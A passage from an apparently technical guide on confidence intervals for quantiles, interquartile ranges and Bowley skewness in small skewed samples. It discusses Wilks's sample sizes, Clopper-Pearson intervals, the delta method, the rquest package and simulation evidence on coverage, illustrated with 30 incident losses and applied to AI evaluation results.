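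### Why no cleverer method can do it with less data

A sample of 30 losses gives no valid upper bound on Q(0.95), not even ten times the largest loss. The reason is similar to the one behind the impossibility theorem for the mean.

Suppose that 94.9% of incidents follow the lognormal distribution and the other 5.1% cost about L, far more than any ordinary loss. Since fewer than 95% of incidents cost less than this, Q(0.95) is about L. A sample of 30 incidents contains none of the expensive ones with probability 0.949^30 ≈ 0.21. Such samples look exactly like lognormal data, so we can choose L large enough to exceed nearly every bound the analyst's formula gives for them. The bound then fails in about 21% of samples, but a 95% bound may fail in at most 5%.

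The same construction works for any p and n with p^n above 0.05. Wilks's sample sizes are therefore the minimum for any finite 95% upper bound that is valid for every distribution, not just for bounds that use the sample maximum. With fewer observations, an analyst must assume something about the distribution, such as a cap on losses or a particular tail shape.

The range from the smallest to the largest of five draws covers the median with probability 1 − 2/32 = 93.8%, so the standard two-sided 95% interval needs six draws. *Inference for Median and a Generalization of HulC* describes a trick that needs only five. The analyst picks any number before seeing the data and, if necessary, stretches the range to include it. The interval can then miss only when all five draws fall on the same side of the median as that number, so its coverage is at least 1 − 1/32 = 96.9%. The interval depends on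 an arbitrary choice, though zero is a natural one for losses. With four draws, no bounded 95% interval for the median exists.

### Comparison with the bootstrap

On ordinary data, the bootstrap, which resamples the observed values, gives much the same interval as the exact method. For the spider webs, the exact interval for the median height is 24 to 38 cm. Four versions of the bootstrap in the University of Virginia tutorial give intervals that start between 24 and 26 cm and end at 38 or 39 cm.

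The methods diverge when the data are sparse or concentrated around the median. *Inference for Median and a Generalization of HulC* simulated this with the distribution function

F(x) = 0.5 + 0.5 × sign(x) × |x|^ρ, for x between −1 and 1.

The median is 0 for every ρ. With ρ below 1 the values cluster at the median, and with ρ = 1 they spread evenly. With ρ = 10 they cluster near each end, and only about one draw in 1,000 lies within 0.5 of the median. The simulation drew 1,000 samples at each of four sizes, from 50 to 1,000 observations, for values of ρ between 0.2 and 10. Only the order-statistic interval maintained 95% coverage throughout. The bootstrap and a related method that uses smaller subsamples did not maintain it when ρ differed from 1.

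A gap around the median is plausible in AI evaluation, for instance if a model either completes a task or fails at the first step. The exact interval also sacrifices little precision when there is no gap. In the same paper's simulations with normal, exponential and beta-distributed data, its width approached that of the standard large-sample interval as the sample grew.

The bootstrap works less well for tail quantiles. The ordinary version can't produce a value above the sample maximum. With 30 draws, that maximum is below Q(0.95) in 21% of samples, so the bootstrap's coverage for Q(0.95) can't exceed 79%. Lehmann and Paromau used a version that extrapolates beyond the largest observation. It still gives an interval when the sample is too small for an exact one, but its coverage then dropped to around 85% in their tests on machine-learning results.

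Other approximate methods extend to small samples. Nagaraja and Nagaraja (2020), in *Distribution‐free Approximate Methods for Constructing Confidence Intervals for Quantiles*, propose one that works for more extreme quantiles with few observations but gives slightly wider intervals. *Self-Normalized Quantile Empirical Saddlepoint Approximation* (2025) reports stable coverage on skewed, heavy-tailed and multimodal data, and much faster computation than the bootstrap. Such methods may do well on the distributions in their simulations, but the argument about L applies to all of them, so for some distributions their upper bounds must fail more often than stated.

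### The same binomial gives an interval for a proportion

So far we have fixed p and estimated a value, such as the median loss. We can also fix a value c and estimate the share of incidents that cost more than c. The number of losses above c is again binomial, but now its probability is unknown. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval leaves out a probability if, under it, a count at least as high as the observed one, or one at least as low, would occur less than 2.5% of the time. It contains all the other probabilities.

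Four of the 30 losses exceed 1 million dollars. If the true share of losses above that amount were 3.8%, 2.5% of samples of 30 would contain four or more of them. If the true share were 30.7%, 2.5% of samples would contain four or fewer. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is therefore 3.8% to 30.7%, which contains the true share of 12.5%.

Clopper-Pearson intervals also reproduce the interval for the median. For any c just below 38, nine of the 30 losses are at or below c, and the interval for the true share of losses at or below c is 14.7% to 49.4%. This excludes 50%, so c is too low to be the median. At 38 the count rises to ten and the interval becomes 17.3% to 52.8%, which includes 50%. The median interval therefore starts at 38, and the same reasoning applied to high values of c shows that it ends at 260.

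The 2015 MIT lecture notes *Order Statistics, Quantiles, and Sample Quantiles* give the formula that links the two calculations. The share of the distribution at or below X(k) follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, and software computes Clopper-Pearson limits from the quantiles of such distributions.

Wilks's sample sizes therefore also apply to tests that record only whether an attack succeeded. If 29 independent attempts all fail, the attacker's true success rate is below 10% with 95% confidence, because 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. Showing that the rate is below 5% with the same confidence takes 59 attempts with no successes, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. If 30 attempts all fail, the two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 0 to 11.6%, slightly wider than the Wilson interval of 0 to 11%. The Clopper-Pearson interval has at least 95% coverage for every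 true rate, while the Wilson interval's coverage falls below 95% for some rates.

Clopper-Pearson applies only to scores with two possible values. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) recommends an interval for the mean of scores with several known values, such as ratings from 1 to 5. On pass-or-fail data, this interval is identical to Clopper-Pearson. Gaffke proposed the underlying test and conjectured that it is valid, which Vlassis and Thomas recently proved. The interval's width approaches that of the normal interval as the sample grows, so for graded evaluations it is a better choice than the much wider Hoeffding interval.

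## How are intervals for the interquartile range and Bowley skewness built?

The exact method for a single quantile does not apply directly to the IQR, because the distance between two ranked observations depends on the distribution's shape as well as on their ranks.

An analyst can build an interval for the interquartile range (IQR) by combining exact intervals for the two quartiles, which keeps the coverage guarantee for every distribution. Alternatively, the analyst can estimate how much the sample IQR varies from one sample to the next and treat its error as roughly normal. This gives only approximate coverage, but it also works for Bowley skewness, for which the exact method is useless on small samples.

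### Combining exact intervals

A 95% interval for the IQR combines a 97.5% interval for each quartile. Each of these misses the true quartile in at most 2.5% of samples, so one or both miss in at most 5%. This reasoning, known as the Bonferroni method, doesn't require the two errors to be independent.

With 30 draws, the number at or below the lower quartile is binomial with probability 0.25. It is 2 or fewer with probability 1.06% and 14 or more with probability 0.82%. The interval from X(3) to X(14) therefore has 98.1% coverage, and so does the mirror-image interval for the upper quartile, from X(17) to X(28). For the 30 losses, these intervals are $6,000 to $78,000 for the lower quartile and $129,000 to $1,590,000 for the upper quartile.

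If both statements are true, the IQR is at least 129 − 78 = 51 and at most 1,590 − 6 = 1,584. The interval from 51 to 1,584 contains the true IQR, 359, but its upper end is 31 times its lower end. As with a single quantile, ties do not invalidate the interval.

The interval for the IQR can be made slightly narrower. The two quartiles divide the draws into three groups, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The sizes of these groups follow a multinomial distribution, whatever the shape of the data. Under this distribution, the probability that both quartile intervals are correct is 96.4%. This is high enough to start the interval for the upper quartile at X(18) instead of X(17), which lowers the probability to 95.1% and raises the lower limit for the IQR from 51 to 74. The analyst must again choose the ranks before seeing the data.

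Bowley skewness needs three intervals, each with at least 98.3% coverage:

| Quantile | Ranks | Coverage | Interval for the 30 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q(0.25) | 2 and 14 | 99.0% | 4 to 78 |
| Q(0.5) | 9 and 22 | 98.4% | 32 to 315 |
| Q(0.75) | 17 and 29 | 99.0% | 129 to 2,680 |

These intervals overlap, so the lower quartile and the median could both be 50, which would make Bowley skewness 1, or the median and the upper quartile could both be 200, which would make it −1. Every value in between is also possible, so the combined interval runs from −1 to 1, the full range of the measure.

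The multinomial refinement doesn't help here, because with 30 draws the median's interval overlaps both quartiles' intervals for every choice of ranks with 95% joint coverage. The three intervals stop overlapping only at about 90 draws. A sharper exact method may exist, perhaps one that tests values of the skewness directly instead of first bounding each quantile.

### How sample quantiles vary together

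Prendergast, Staudte and various colleagues developed approximate intervals. Their method starts from the quantile density q(u), the rate at which the quantile rises with u. For the lognormal distribution behind the 30 losses, q (in thousands of dollars) is 163 at the lower quartile, 501 at the median and 2,425 at the upper quartile. Raising u by one percentage point therefore increases the loss by about $1,600 near the lower quartile and about $24,000 near the upper quartile.

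Write Q̂(u) for the sample quantile. In large samples of size n,

n × variance of Q̂(u) ≈ u(1 − u) × q(u)²,

n × covariance of Q̂(u) and Q̂(v) ≈ u(1 − v) × q(u) × q(v), for u < v.

The covariance is positive because a sample with too many small values pulls all its quantiles down. *When large n is not enough* points out that the correlation doesn't depend on the distribution. It is 1/3 between the two quartiles and 0.58 between the median and either quartile.

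The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. For the IQR this gives

variance of the sample IQR ≈ [3q(0.25)² + 3q(0.75)² − 2q(0.25)q(0.75)] / 16n.

With the true quantile densities and n = 30, the standard error is 188, so the 95% margin is 1.96 × 188 = 368. Nearly all of the margin comes from the upper quartile, where the losses are sparse. The interpolation rule that Prendergast and Staudte use puts the sample quartiles at 25.6 and 392.8, which gives a sample IQR of 367 and an interval from −1 to 735. An IQR can't be negative, so a symmetric margin is a poor fit at this sample size, even when the true quantile densities are known.

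### The delta method for Bowley skewness

Bowley skewness is a ratio, so its error depends on the errors in both parts. Let S = Q(0.75) + Q(0.25) − 2Q(0.5) be the numerator, R the IQR and B = S/R the skewness. The estimate's error is exactly

Ŝ/R̂ − B = (Ŝ − B × R̂) / R̂.

The delta method replaces the R̂ in the denominator with the true R, which makes little difference when the sample is large. What remains is a weighted sum of three sample quantiles, and the formulas above give its variance:

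Ŝ − B × R̂ = (1 − B) × Q̂(0.75) + (1 + B) × Q̂(0.25) − 2 × Q̂(0.5).

For the lognormal behind the losses, S = 385 + 26 − 200 = 211 and R = 359, so B = 0.588. Arachchige and Prendergast list the same value for a lognormal whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 2. The three coefficients are then 0.412, 1.588 and −2. Multiplying each by its quantile density gives 999 for the upper quartile, 259 for the lower quartile and −1,003 for the median. The variance of the weighted sum, times n, is

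(3/16)(999² + 259²) + (1/4)(1,003²) − (1/4)(999 × 1,003) − (1/4)(259 × 1,003) + (1/8)(999 × 259) ≈ 168,000.

Dividing by R², which is about 129,000, gives 1.30. Dividing that by 30 gives 0.043, whose square root, 0.21, is the standard error. The margin is 1.96 × 0.21 = 0.41. The sample skewness of the 30 losses is 0.59, so the interval is 0.59 ± 0.41, or 0.18 to 1.00.

This interval shows that the middle half of the distribution is skewed to the right, but it gives very little information about how strongly. A Bowley skewness of 0.18 is less than the exponential distribution's 0.26, and 1 is the maximum. The margin also depends on the assumption that the analyst knows the true density.

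The variance formula comes from *Inference for quantile measures of skewness* (Staudte, 2014), which also gives a rule for choosing the sample size. Of the 15 distribution families Staudte compared, the Cauchy, a symmetric distribution with very heavy tails, always had the widest interval. A margin of ±0.1 requires about 950 observations for the Cauchy and about 500 for the lognormal above.

Staudte also considered replacing the quartiles with another symmetric pair of quantiles, such as Q(0.1) and Q(0.9). The quartiles gave the smallest worst-case width, which is a good reason to prefer them when the distribution's shape is unknown, though other pairs can be better for particular distributions.

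### Estimating the quantile density

Estimating the quantile density q from the data is harder than estimating the quantile itself. According to Prendergast and Staudte, the mean squared error of the estimated quantile falls in proportion to 1/n, but that of the estimated quantile density falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/n^(4/5). They concluded that estimating the interval's width needs more care than estimating its centre.

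Their estimator is a weighted sum of the ranked observations:

q̂(u) = Σ X(i) × [k(u − (i − 1)/n) − k(u − i/n)].

The kernel k is a weighting function in the shape of an upside-down parabola:

k(y) = (3/4b) × [1 − (y/b)²] for y between −b and b, and 0 elsewhere.

Away from the ends of the data, the sum can be rearranged into a weighted sum of the gaps between neighbouring observations, with most weight on the gaps nearest to u, so wide gaps give a large estimate.

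A small bandwidth b uses only a few gaps, so the estimate is noisy. A large b includes gaps from regions where the density is quite different, so the estimate is biased. The mean squared error adds up both problems:

b⁴ × q″(u)² / 100 + 3q(u)² / (5bn),

where q″ measures how sharply the quantile density curves. The first term is the squared bias and the second is the noise. The total is smallest when

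b = 1.72 × [q(u)/q″(u)]^(2/5) / n^(1/5).

Prendergast and Staudte call the ratio q/q″ the quantile optimality ratio. It stays the same if every loss is converted to another currency, so it depends only on the distribution's shape. For their reference distribution, a lognormal whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is φ(z)²/(2 + 3z + 2z²), where z is the standard normal quantile at u and φ is the standard normal density.

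*When large n is not enough* includes a short R script for this calculation. With 30 observations, its bandwidth at the upper quartile is 0.184, so the estimate uses gaps between observations from about the 57th to the 93rd percentile, and the largest loss, 7,050, does not affect it. At the lower quartile, the formula gives a bandwidth of 0.365, which would extend below the smallest observation, so the script cuts it to 0.25. Prendergast and Staudte found this correction essential for low quantiles of non-negative data.

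Pasquazzi estimated the density differently, from one order statistic on each side of the quantile. At the upper quartile of the 30 losses, these are X(18) and X(28), which are 1,438 apart. They are the ends of an interval for the quantile that should extend about 1.96 standard errors on each side, so the distance between them gives the standard error, which in turn gives the density.

The table compares both estimates with the truth. The last two rows give the 95% margins that follow from them.

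| | True density | Kernel estimate | Order-statistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| q(0.25) | 163 | 183 | 194 |
| q(0.5) | 501 | 729 | 620 |
| q(0.75) | 2,425 | 3,648 | 4,640 |
| Margin for the IQR | ±368 | ±556 | ±710 |
| Margin for Bowley skewness | ±0.41 | ±0.59 | ±0.66 |

Both methods overestimate the quantile density, by about half or more at the upper quartile. The 30 losses are evenly spaced quantiles of their distribution, so sampling error can't explain this. The quantile density of a right-skewed distribution curves upwards, so when it is averaged over a neighbourhood, the sparse side raises the average more than the dense side lowers it. The error makes the intervals too wide, which is safer than too narrow. Pasquazzi's variance estimates were also often off by more than 30% in simulations, even with 80 observations.

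The estimate at the upper quartile also depends on the reference distribution. It is 3,648 with a lognormal, about 4,850 with an exponential, and about 3,060 with a Pareto whose tail index is 1. The Pareto estimate is closest to the true value. Prendergast and Staudte recommend either the lognormal or that Pareto for right-skewed data that can't be negative, and found the exponential too conservative.

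They also tried fitting a flexible four-parameter family, the generalised lambda distribution, only to set the bandwidth. An imperfect fit therefore does less damage than it would if the analyst read the quantiles off the fitted curve. The method worked well for many distribution shapes with at least 100 observations.

### Transforming the scale

With the kernel estimates, the plain interval for the IQR is 367 ± 556, or −189 to 924. Taking logarithms keeps the interval positive. The standard error of the log IQR is approximately the IQR's standard error divided by its estimate, here 284/367 = 0.77. The interval on the log scale is therefore log 367 ± 1.52. To convert back, we divide and multiply 367 by 4.55, which gives 81 to 1,671.

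This interval is no narrower than the exact one, which was 74 to 1,584 in its sharper form. So for the IQR of a small, heavy-tailed sample, the guarantee can add almost no width. The approximate method does better as the sample grows. Bonferroni intervals eventually become about 25% wider than normal-approximation intervals for this lognormal, and almost twice as wide for a symmetric distribution.

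Bowley skewness can be negative, so taking its logarithm isn't an option. *Inference for quantile measures of skewness* uses a variance-stabilising transformation instead. The standard error of the estimate depends on the true skewness B, since

n × variance of B̂ ≈ a₀ + a₁B + a₂B².

Here a₀ is n × variance(Ŝ)/R², a₁ is −2n × covariance(Ŝ, R̂)/R² and a₂ is n × variance(R̂)/R². The transformation changes the scale so that the standard error is roughly constant. An ordinary margin is added on the new scale, and the limits are then converted back:

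limits for B = {D × sinh[sinh⁻¹((a₁ + 2a₂B̂)/D) ± 1.96√(a₂/n)] − a₁} / 2a₂,

where D = √(4a₀a₂ − a₁²) and sinh is the hyperbolic sine, (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2.

| Interval for the skewness of the 30 losses | True density | Kernel estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Delta method | 0.18 to 1.00 | 0.00 to 1.18 |
| Variance-stabilised | 0.01 to 0.97 | −0.50 to 1.19 |

Two of the upper limits are impossible because Bowley skewness can't exceed 1, but the analyst can cut the intervals off at 1 without losing coverage. The lower limits are more of a problem because, with estimated densities, the delta method's interval only just excludes zero, while the other extends well into negative values. Thirty losses from a strongly skewed distribution are therefore too few to show reliably that it is skewed, and an analyst who tried both methods could pick the more convenient answer.

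Staudte found that variance stabilisation gave more powerful tests of skewness than dividing the sample value of S by its standard error. That is a reason to use it in larger samples, but on these 30 losses it mostly widens the interval.

The formula can also fail. Staudte (2014), in *Inference for Quantile Measures of Kurtosis, Peakedness and Tail-weight*, applied the same method to ratios of two ranges, such as the width of the middle 80% divided by that of the middle third. In smaller samples from heavy-tailed distributions, outliers sometimes distorted the density estimates so much that D² was negative and no interval could be computed. The formula in that paper also misprints 1/(2a₂) as 1/a₂.

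### What rquest computes

The rquest package automates the delta-method calculation. Dedduwakumara, Prendergast and Staudte (2025) released version 1.0.5 in June 2025. Its main function, `q.test`, takes a data set and the name of a measure, such as "median", "iqr" or "bowley", and returns an estimate, a confidence interval and a test of the measure against a chosen value. A second function, `qcov`, returns the estimated variances and covariances of any set of sample quantiles.

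Users can define their own measures by listing the quantiles and a coefficient for each. The IQR, for example, has coefficients of −1 for Q(0.25) and 1 for Q(0.75). A ratio needs one list for the numerator and one for the denominator. The package combines the coefficients with the covariance matrix, as in the Bowley skewness calculation above. It can work on a log scale for ratios that are always positive.

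Prendergast and colleagues demonstrate the package on the remission times of bladder cancer patients, in months. (Their text mentions 132 patients, but the printed output implies 128.)

| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.4 | 7.5 to 11.2 |
| Median | 6.4 | 5.1 to 7.7 |
| Upper quartile | not printed | 9.2 to 14.6 |

Nearly 70% of the remission times are below the mean. The authors also point out that the interval for the median is more than a month narrower than the one for the mean, but this is a weak argument for the median because the two intervals estimate different quantities.

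The paper contains one misprint that could mislead users. Bowley skewness has a general form for any p below 0.5:

[Q(1 − p) + Q(p) − 2Q(0.5)] / [Q(1 − p) − Q(p)].

The paper's equation for this general form divides by the IQR, but its table of built-in measures divides by Q(1 − p) − Q(p), the standard denominator and the one Arachchige and Prendergast give. The two agree only when p = 0.25. For the losses' underlying lognormal distribution and p = 0.1, the standard form gives 0.86, while dividing by the IQR gives 3.1, far outside the measure's range of −1 to 1.

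The default settings also need care, because rquest sets its bandwidth from a lognormal reference even when the data are far from lognormal. In one of the paper's examples, `qcov` estimates the variances of sample quartiles from 100 normal draws. The distribution is symmetric, so both variances should be about 0.0186, but `qcov` returns 0.0148 for the lower quartile and 0.0379 for the upper one.

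Part of that difference is due to chance, but Prendergast and Staudte had already found that the lognormal bandwidth gave very poor coverage for low quantiles in samples of 100 observations from symmetric distributions. Evaluation scores that can be negative, or that bunch near a maximum, need a different reference distribution, which the user can supply. For single quantiles in small samples, the rquest paper suggests that the method in the R package Qtools may be preferable.

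### Comparing two samples

People who evaluate AI systems often want to compare two models, or one model before and after a change. If the samples are independent, the variance of the difference between two estimates is the sum of their variances. This variance can be used to build an interval for the difference in medians, IQRs or Bowley skewness, and `q.test` does this when given two data sets.

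It is better to calculate an interval for the difference between two groups than to check whether their separate intervals overlap, because those can overlap even when the groups differ. Prendergast and Staudte illustrate this with the heart rates of 65 men and 65 women, comparing a quantile near the most common value in each group. The separate 99% intervals, 70.3 to 75.7 and 74.4 to 81.9 beats per minute, overlap, but the 99% interval for the difference is 0.5 to 9.8, which excludes zero.

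For comparing spread, a ratio is often more natural than a difference. *Interval estimators for ratios of independent quantiles and interquantile ranges* (Arachchige, Cairns and Prendergast, 2018) builds intervals for the squared ratio of two IQRs. If two distributions differ only in location and scale, this squared ratio equals the ratio of their variances, so the interval can replace the standard F-test, which is unreliable for skewed data. The interval is calculated on a log scale, where the squared relative standard errors of the two IQRs add.

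Suppose we compare the IQRs of two samples of 30, both drawn from distributions shaped like the lognormal above. Each log IQR has a standard error of 0.52 if the density is known, so the standard error of their difference is 0.52 × √2 = 0.74. The interval for the ratio of the IQRs extends by a factor of about 4.3 in each direction. One sample IQR must therefore be more than four times the other for the interval to exclude a ratio of 1, and the required ratio is even larger when the density has to be estimated.

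For skewed data, Arachchige and colleagues recommend replacing the quartiles with Q(0.2) and Q(0.8), which usually makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The best pair, Q(p) and Q(1 − p), depends on the distribution's tail. The optimal p is 0.19 for a lognormal whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, but for a Pareto-type distribution with a tail index of 1 it is 0.28, closer to the median than the quartiles are.

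A quantile-based comparison can reverse the conclusion from a standard one. Prendergast and colleagues compared house prices in two neighbouring suburbs of Melbourne, with 411 sales in Bundoora and 39 in Kingsbury. The standard deviation divided by the mean was 0.65 in Bundoora and 0.51 in Kingsbury, so prices seemed to vary more in Bundoora. They also used 0.75 × IQR/median, which is close to that ratio for normally distributed data but ignores extreme prices. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of Bundoora's value to Kingsbury's was 0.43 to 0.97, so typical prices varied less in Bundoora. The standard measure gave the opposite result because of a few very expensive sales. Neither result is wrong, and the standard measure is useful to people who care about those sales, such as someone insuring the houses.

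For skewness, the choice of quantiles can decide the outcome. Arachchige and Prendergast compared the number of doctor visits by 987 men and 2,079 women in an American survey of older people:

| Quantiles used | Skewness, men | Skewness, women | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q(0.25) and Q(0.75) | 0.20 | 0.27 | −0.19 to 0.05 |
| Q(0.2) and Q(0.8) | 0.23 | 0.50 | −0.39 to −0.15 |
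| Q(0.1) and Q(0.9) | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

Women's visits are clearly more skewed with the second pair of quantiles, but not with the first or third. Visits are whole numbers, so a small change in p can move a sample quantile by a whole visit or leave it unchanged. The formulas assume a smooth density, which whole-number data don't have, and the intervals don't allow for these jumps. Arachchige and Prendergast address this by averaging the skewness over all values of p. A simpler option is to commit to the quartiles before looking at the data, though this doesn't make the density smoother.

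## How many observations do these intervals need?

In simulations with 40 or 50 observations, 95% intervals for Bowley skewness contained the true value at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were often too wide to show which way the data were skewed, and intervals for quantiles far from the median needed hundreds of observations to reach the right coverage. The rquest guideline that results are reliable above about 30 observations is therefore roughly right about coverage near the centre of a distribution, but a user could easily mistake it for a claim about precision.

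### The claim and the evidence behind it

Prendergast and colleagues state the claim broadly in their summary. They are more cautious in their account of the theory, where they write only that such intervals can have good coverage with samples of at least about 30. They rely on earlier studies in both places.

The simulations in those studies mostly used larger samples. Prendergast and Staudte, and Arachchige and Prendergast, used at least 50 observations, while *When large n is not enough* and Staudte's study of tail weight used at least 100. The authors have also changed what they call a moderate sample. *When large n is not enough* calls samples of 100 to 500 moderate, and Prendergast and Staudte treat 50 as small.

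Some evidence supports using smaller samples. *Robust analogs to the Coefficient of Variation* (2019) reports that an interval Bonett published in 2006 for a related measure, the coefficient of quartile variation, had good coverage even in small samples. But this is only indirect evidence about the method in rquest, which is about a decade newer than Bonett's.

### Coverage for single quantiles

Prendergast and Staudte simulated data from four symmetric distributions, ranging from the normal to the very heavy-tailed Cauchy. They estimated quantiles from Q(0.05) to Q(0.95), drew 10,000 samples for each setting and compared four bandwidths, each optimal for one of the distributions. The Cauchy bandwidth worked best. The table shows where 95% intervals computed with it had close to 95% coverage for all four distributions.

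| Observations | Quantiles with coverage near 95% | Expected observations beyond the outermost quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Q(0.2) to Q(0.8) | 20 |
| 200 | Q(0.15) to Q(0.85) | 30 |
| 400 | Q(0.1) to Q(0.9) | 40 |
| 800 | Q(0.05) to Q(0.95) | 40 |

The last column suggests that, as a rule of thumb, the method needs 20 to 40 observations beyond the quantile. A sample of 30 has only seven or eight above its upper quartile. The other three bandwidths gave intervals that were too wide, and at 100 observations Prendergast and Staudte judged them far too conservative to be useful.

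The results were better for skewed data that cannot be negative, which resemble incident losses more closely. With 400 observations, the lognormal bandwidth gave satisfactory coverage from Q(0.05) to Q(0.95) for lognormal, exponential and two Pareto-type distributions. For lognormal data, 100 observations were enough over this range, but that test was favourable because the bandwidth matched the distribution. When Prendergast and Staudte applied the lognormal bandwidth to nearly symmetric data, coverage below Q(0.4) was too high even with 500 observations.

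With 50 observations, the intervals worked reasonably well near the middle of the distribution, but their coverage could be very poor for low and high quantiles, because a small sample has few observations there for estimating the density.

For samples this small, Prendergast and Staudte recommend fitting a generalised lambda distribution and reading the density from the fitted curve. All 50 observations then contribute to the estimate at every quantile, and coverage was good over a wide range. But the method assumes that the true distribution is close to one in the fitted family. If it isn't, coverage can get worse as the sample grows, because the interval narrows while the error in the curve remains.

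### What happens to the median at 30 observations

A rough calculation for the lognormal distribution behind the 30 losses shows why coverage can be about right in a small sample even when the formula is inaccurate.

The logarithm of the sample median has a standard error of 0.46, as derived below. Suppose the estimated quantile density is proportional to the sample median, as the true density is to the true median for a lognormal of fixed shape, and the constant of proportionality is correct. The plain interval is then the sample median plus or minus 90% of itself. It misses the true median of 100 when the sample median is below 100/1.90 = 53, which is 1.4 standard errors too low on the log scale. This happens in about 8% of samples, so coverage is only 92%.

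But the kernel estimate for the 30 losses was 46% too high at the median. If it were 46% too high in every sample, the margin would be 131% of the sample median. The interval would then miss only when the sample median was below 43, so coverage would be about 97%.

The skewed distribution of the sample median lowers coverage, and the overestimated density raises it. The two errors roughly cancel in this example, but they may not for other distributions. The exact interval for the median is the better choice because it has 95.7% coverage at this sample size without relying on errors to cancel.

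### Coverage for Bowley skewness

Pasquazzi tested intervals for Bowley skewness directly, using samples of 40 and 80 from two artificial populations of 800 values. Both populations were built by adding random noise to lognormal values. The noise had the same spread everywhere in one population and grew with the value in the other. The table shows the results for simple random sampling, with 1,000 samples in each case.

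| True Bowley skewness | Observations | Coverage | Average 95% margin | Margin from the actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 40 | 98.1% | ±0.53 | ±0.39 |
| 0.04 | 80 | 97.6% | ±0.32 | ±0.28 |
| 0.32 | 40 | 98.7% | ±0.57 | ±0.39 |
| 0.32 | 80 | 96.3% | ±0.32 | ±0.28 |

The last column uses the actual spread of the estimates instead of the standard error an analyst would calculate from one sample. At 40 observations, the calculated margins were 35% to 46% too large. Coverage was therefore safe, but a typical interval for the more skewed population, about −0.25 to 0.89, was too wide to show that the population was skewed.

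Pasquazzi also tried stratified samples and a second estimator. Across all 16 combinations, coverage for Bowley skewness was between 95.7% and 98.7%. Coverage for the mean on the same samples was between 88.6% and 96.2%, and was below 95% in 15 of the 16. This is good evidence that quantile intervals can be more reliable than intervals for the mean in small, skewed samples.

Arachchige and Prendergast simulated intervals for a skewness measure that has the same numerator as Bowley skewness but divides by the distance from the lower quartile to the median instead of by the IQR. If B is the Bowley skewness, this measure is 2B/(1 − B), so it has no upper limit. With 50 observations, coverage was between 95.0% and 95.5% for all five distributions they tested, including the lognormal and a Pareto-type distribution.

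The intervals were wide, however. For a lognormal whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the true value of the measure is 0.96, and the average interval at 50 observations was 4.47 wide. Centred on the true value, such an interval would run from −1.3 to 3.2, which covers every Bowley skewness from −1, the minimum, to 0.62.

We can compare these widths with those that the large-sample formula gives when the density is known:

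| Observations | Average simulated width | Width with the true density | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.47 | 3.18 | 41% |
| 100 | 2.72 | 2.25 | 21% |
| 200 | 1.80 | 1.59 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 5% |

Estimating the density therefore makes the intervals substantially wider in small samples. If a planner uses the formula to choose a sample size below about 200, the intervals are likely to be wider than it predicts.

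When Arachchige and Prendergast replaced the quartiles with Q(0.05) and Q(0.95), coverage at 50 observations was still between 95.5% and 96.4%. This seems to conflict with the poor coverage that Prendergast and Staudte found for single quantiles in the tails. The high coverage may be partly due to very wide intervals, which for the lognormal had an average width of 12.9 when the true value was 4.2.

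Averaging Bowley's coefficient over all symmetric pairs of quantiles did not help in small samples. With 50 observations, coverage was at least 99.6%, and for one Pareto-type distribution the average interval was 6.2 wide, even though the measure always lies between −1 and 1.

### Ratios and tail weight

The difference between coverage and width is clearest for ratios of quantiles further into the tails. *When large n is not enough* studied ratios such as Q(0.9)/Q(0.1), which economists use to measure income inequality. For a Pareto-type distribution with a tail index of 2, the true ratio is 40.

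| Observations | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96.0% | 84 |
| 250 | 95.9% | 43 |
| 500 | 95.7% | 28 |
| 1,000 | 95.6% | 19 |
| 10,000 | 95.7% | 5.9 |

Coverage was good at every sample size, but the interval's width was twice the ratio at 100 observations and still 15% of the ratio at 10,000. For Q(0.95)/Q(0.05), whose true value is 134, the average width at 100 observations was 611 with the variance-stabilising method and 2,586 with the logarithmic method. The averages differ so much because a few samples produce enormous intervals.

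The same paper tested data with exact zeros, which violate the assumption of a smooth density. With 5% zeros, coverage ranged from 92.3% to 98.2% in samples of 1,000 to 10,000. It reports no results for ratios involving Q(0.05) in this case, because about half the estimates of that quantile would be zero.

Staudte's study measured tail weight as the width of roughly the middle 80% of the distribution divided by the width of the middle third. This ratio is 3 for a normal distribution and larger for heavier tails. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals in 40,000 simulated samples per case.

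| Distribution | n = 100 | n = 400 | n = 1,000 | n = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96.6% | 95.7% | 95.3% | 95.4% |
| Lognormal (s = 1) | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| Pareto (tail index 2) | 93.2% | 93.9% | 94.3% | 94.6% |
| Cauchy | 94.8% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Skewed Cauchy | 90.0% | 92.2% | 93.2% | 94.3% |

Staudte concluded that the intervals are accurate with at least 400 observations. That is reasonable for most of these distributions, but not for the skewed Cauchy, whose coverage at 4,000 observations was still slightly below that of the ordinary Cauchy at 100. The two have the same tail-weight ratio, so the difference comes from skewness. Staudte could not report an average width for the skewed Cauchy at 100 observations because the method sometimes returned no interval.

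These results may make rquest look somewhat worse than it is, because Staudte used an older density estimator. Prendergast and Staudte later found in a small simulation that their own estimator was better, especially for low and high quantiles. But a better estimator cannot make the intervals much narrower than those given by the large-sample formula.

### How width depends on sample size

The standard errors in the large-sample formulas shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the margin of error takes four times as many observations. The number needed depends on the measure and the distribution.

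Take the median of the lognormal distribution behind the 30 losses. Its quantile density there is 501, which is 5.01 times the median, so the standard error of the log median is

√(0.5 × 0.5/n) × 5.01 = 2.51/√n.

With n = 30 this is 0.46, and the 95% margin is 1.96 × 0.46 = 0.90. Since e^0.90 is about 2.45, the interval runs from the sample median divided by 2.45 to the sample median times 2.45. The exact interval for the 30 losses, from 38 to 260, is about as wide, with a factor of 2.6 in each direction.

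To know the median to within a factor k, we need

n = (1.96 × 2.51 / ln k)².

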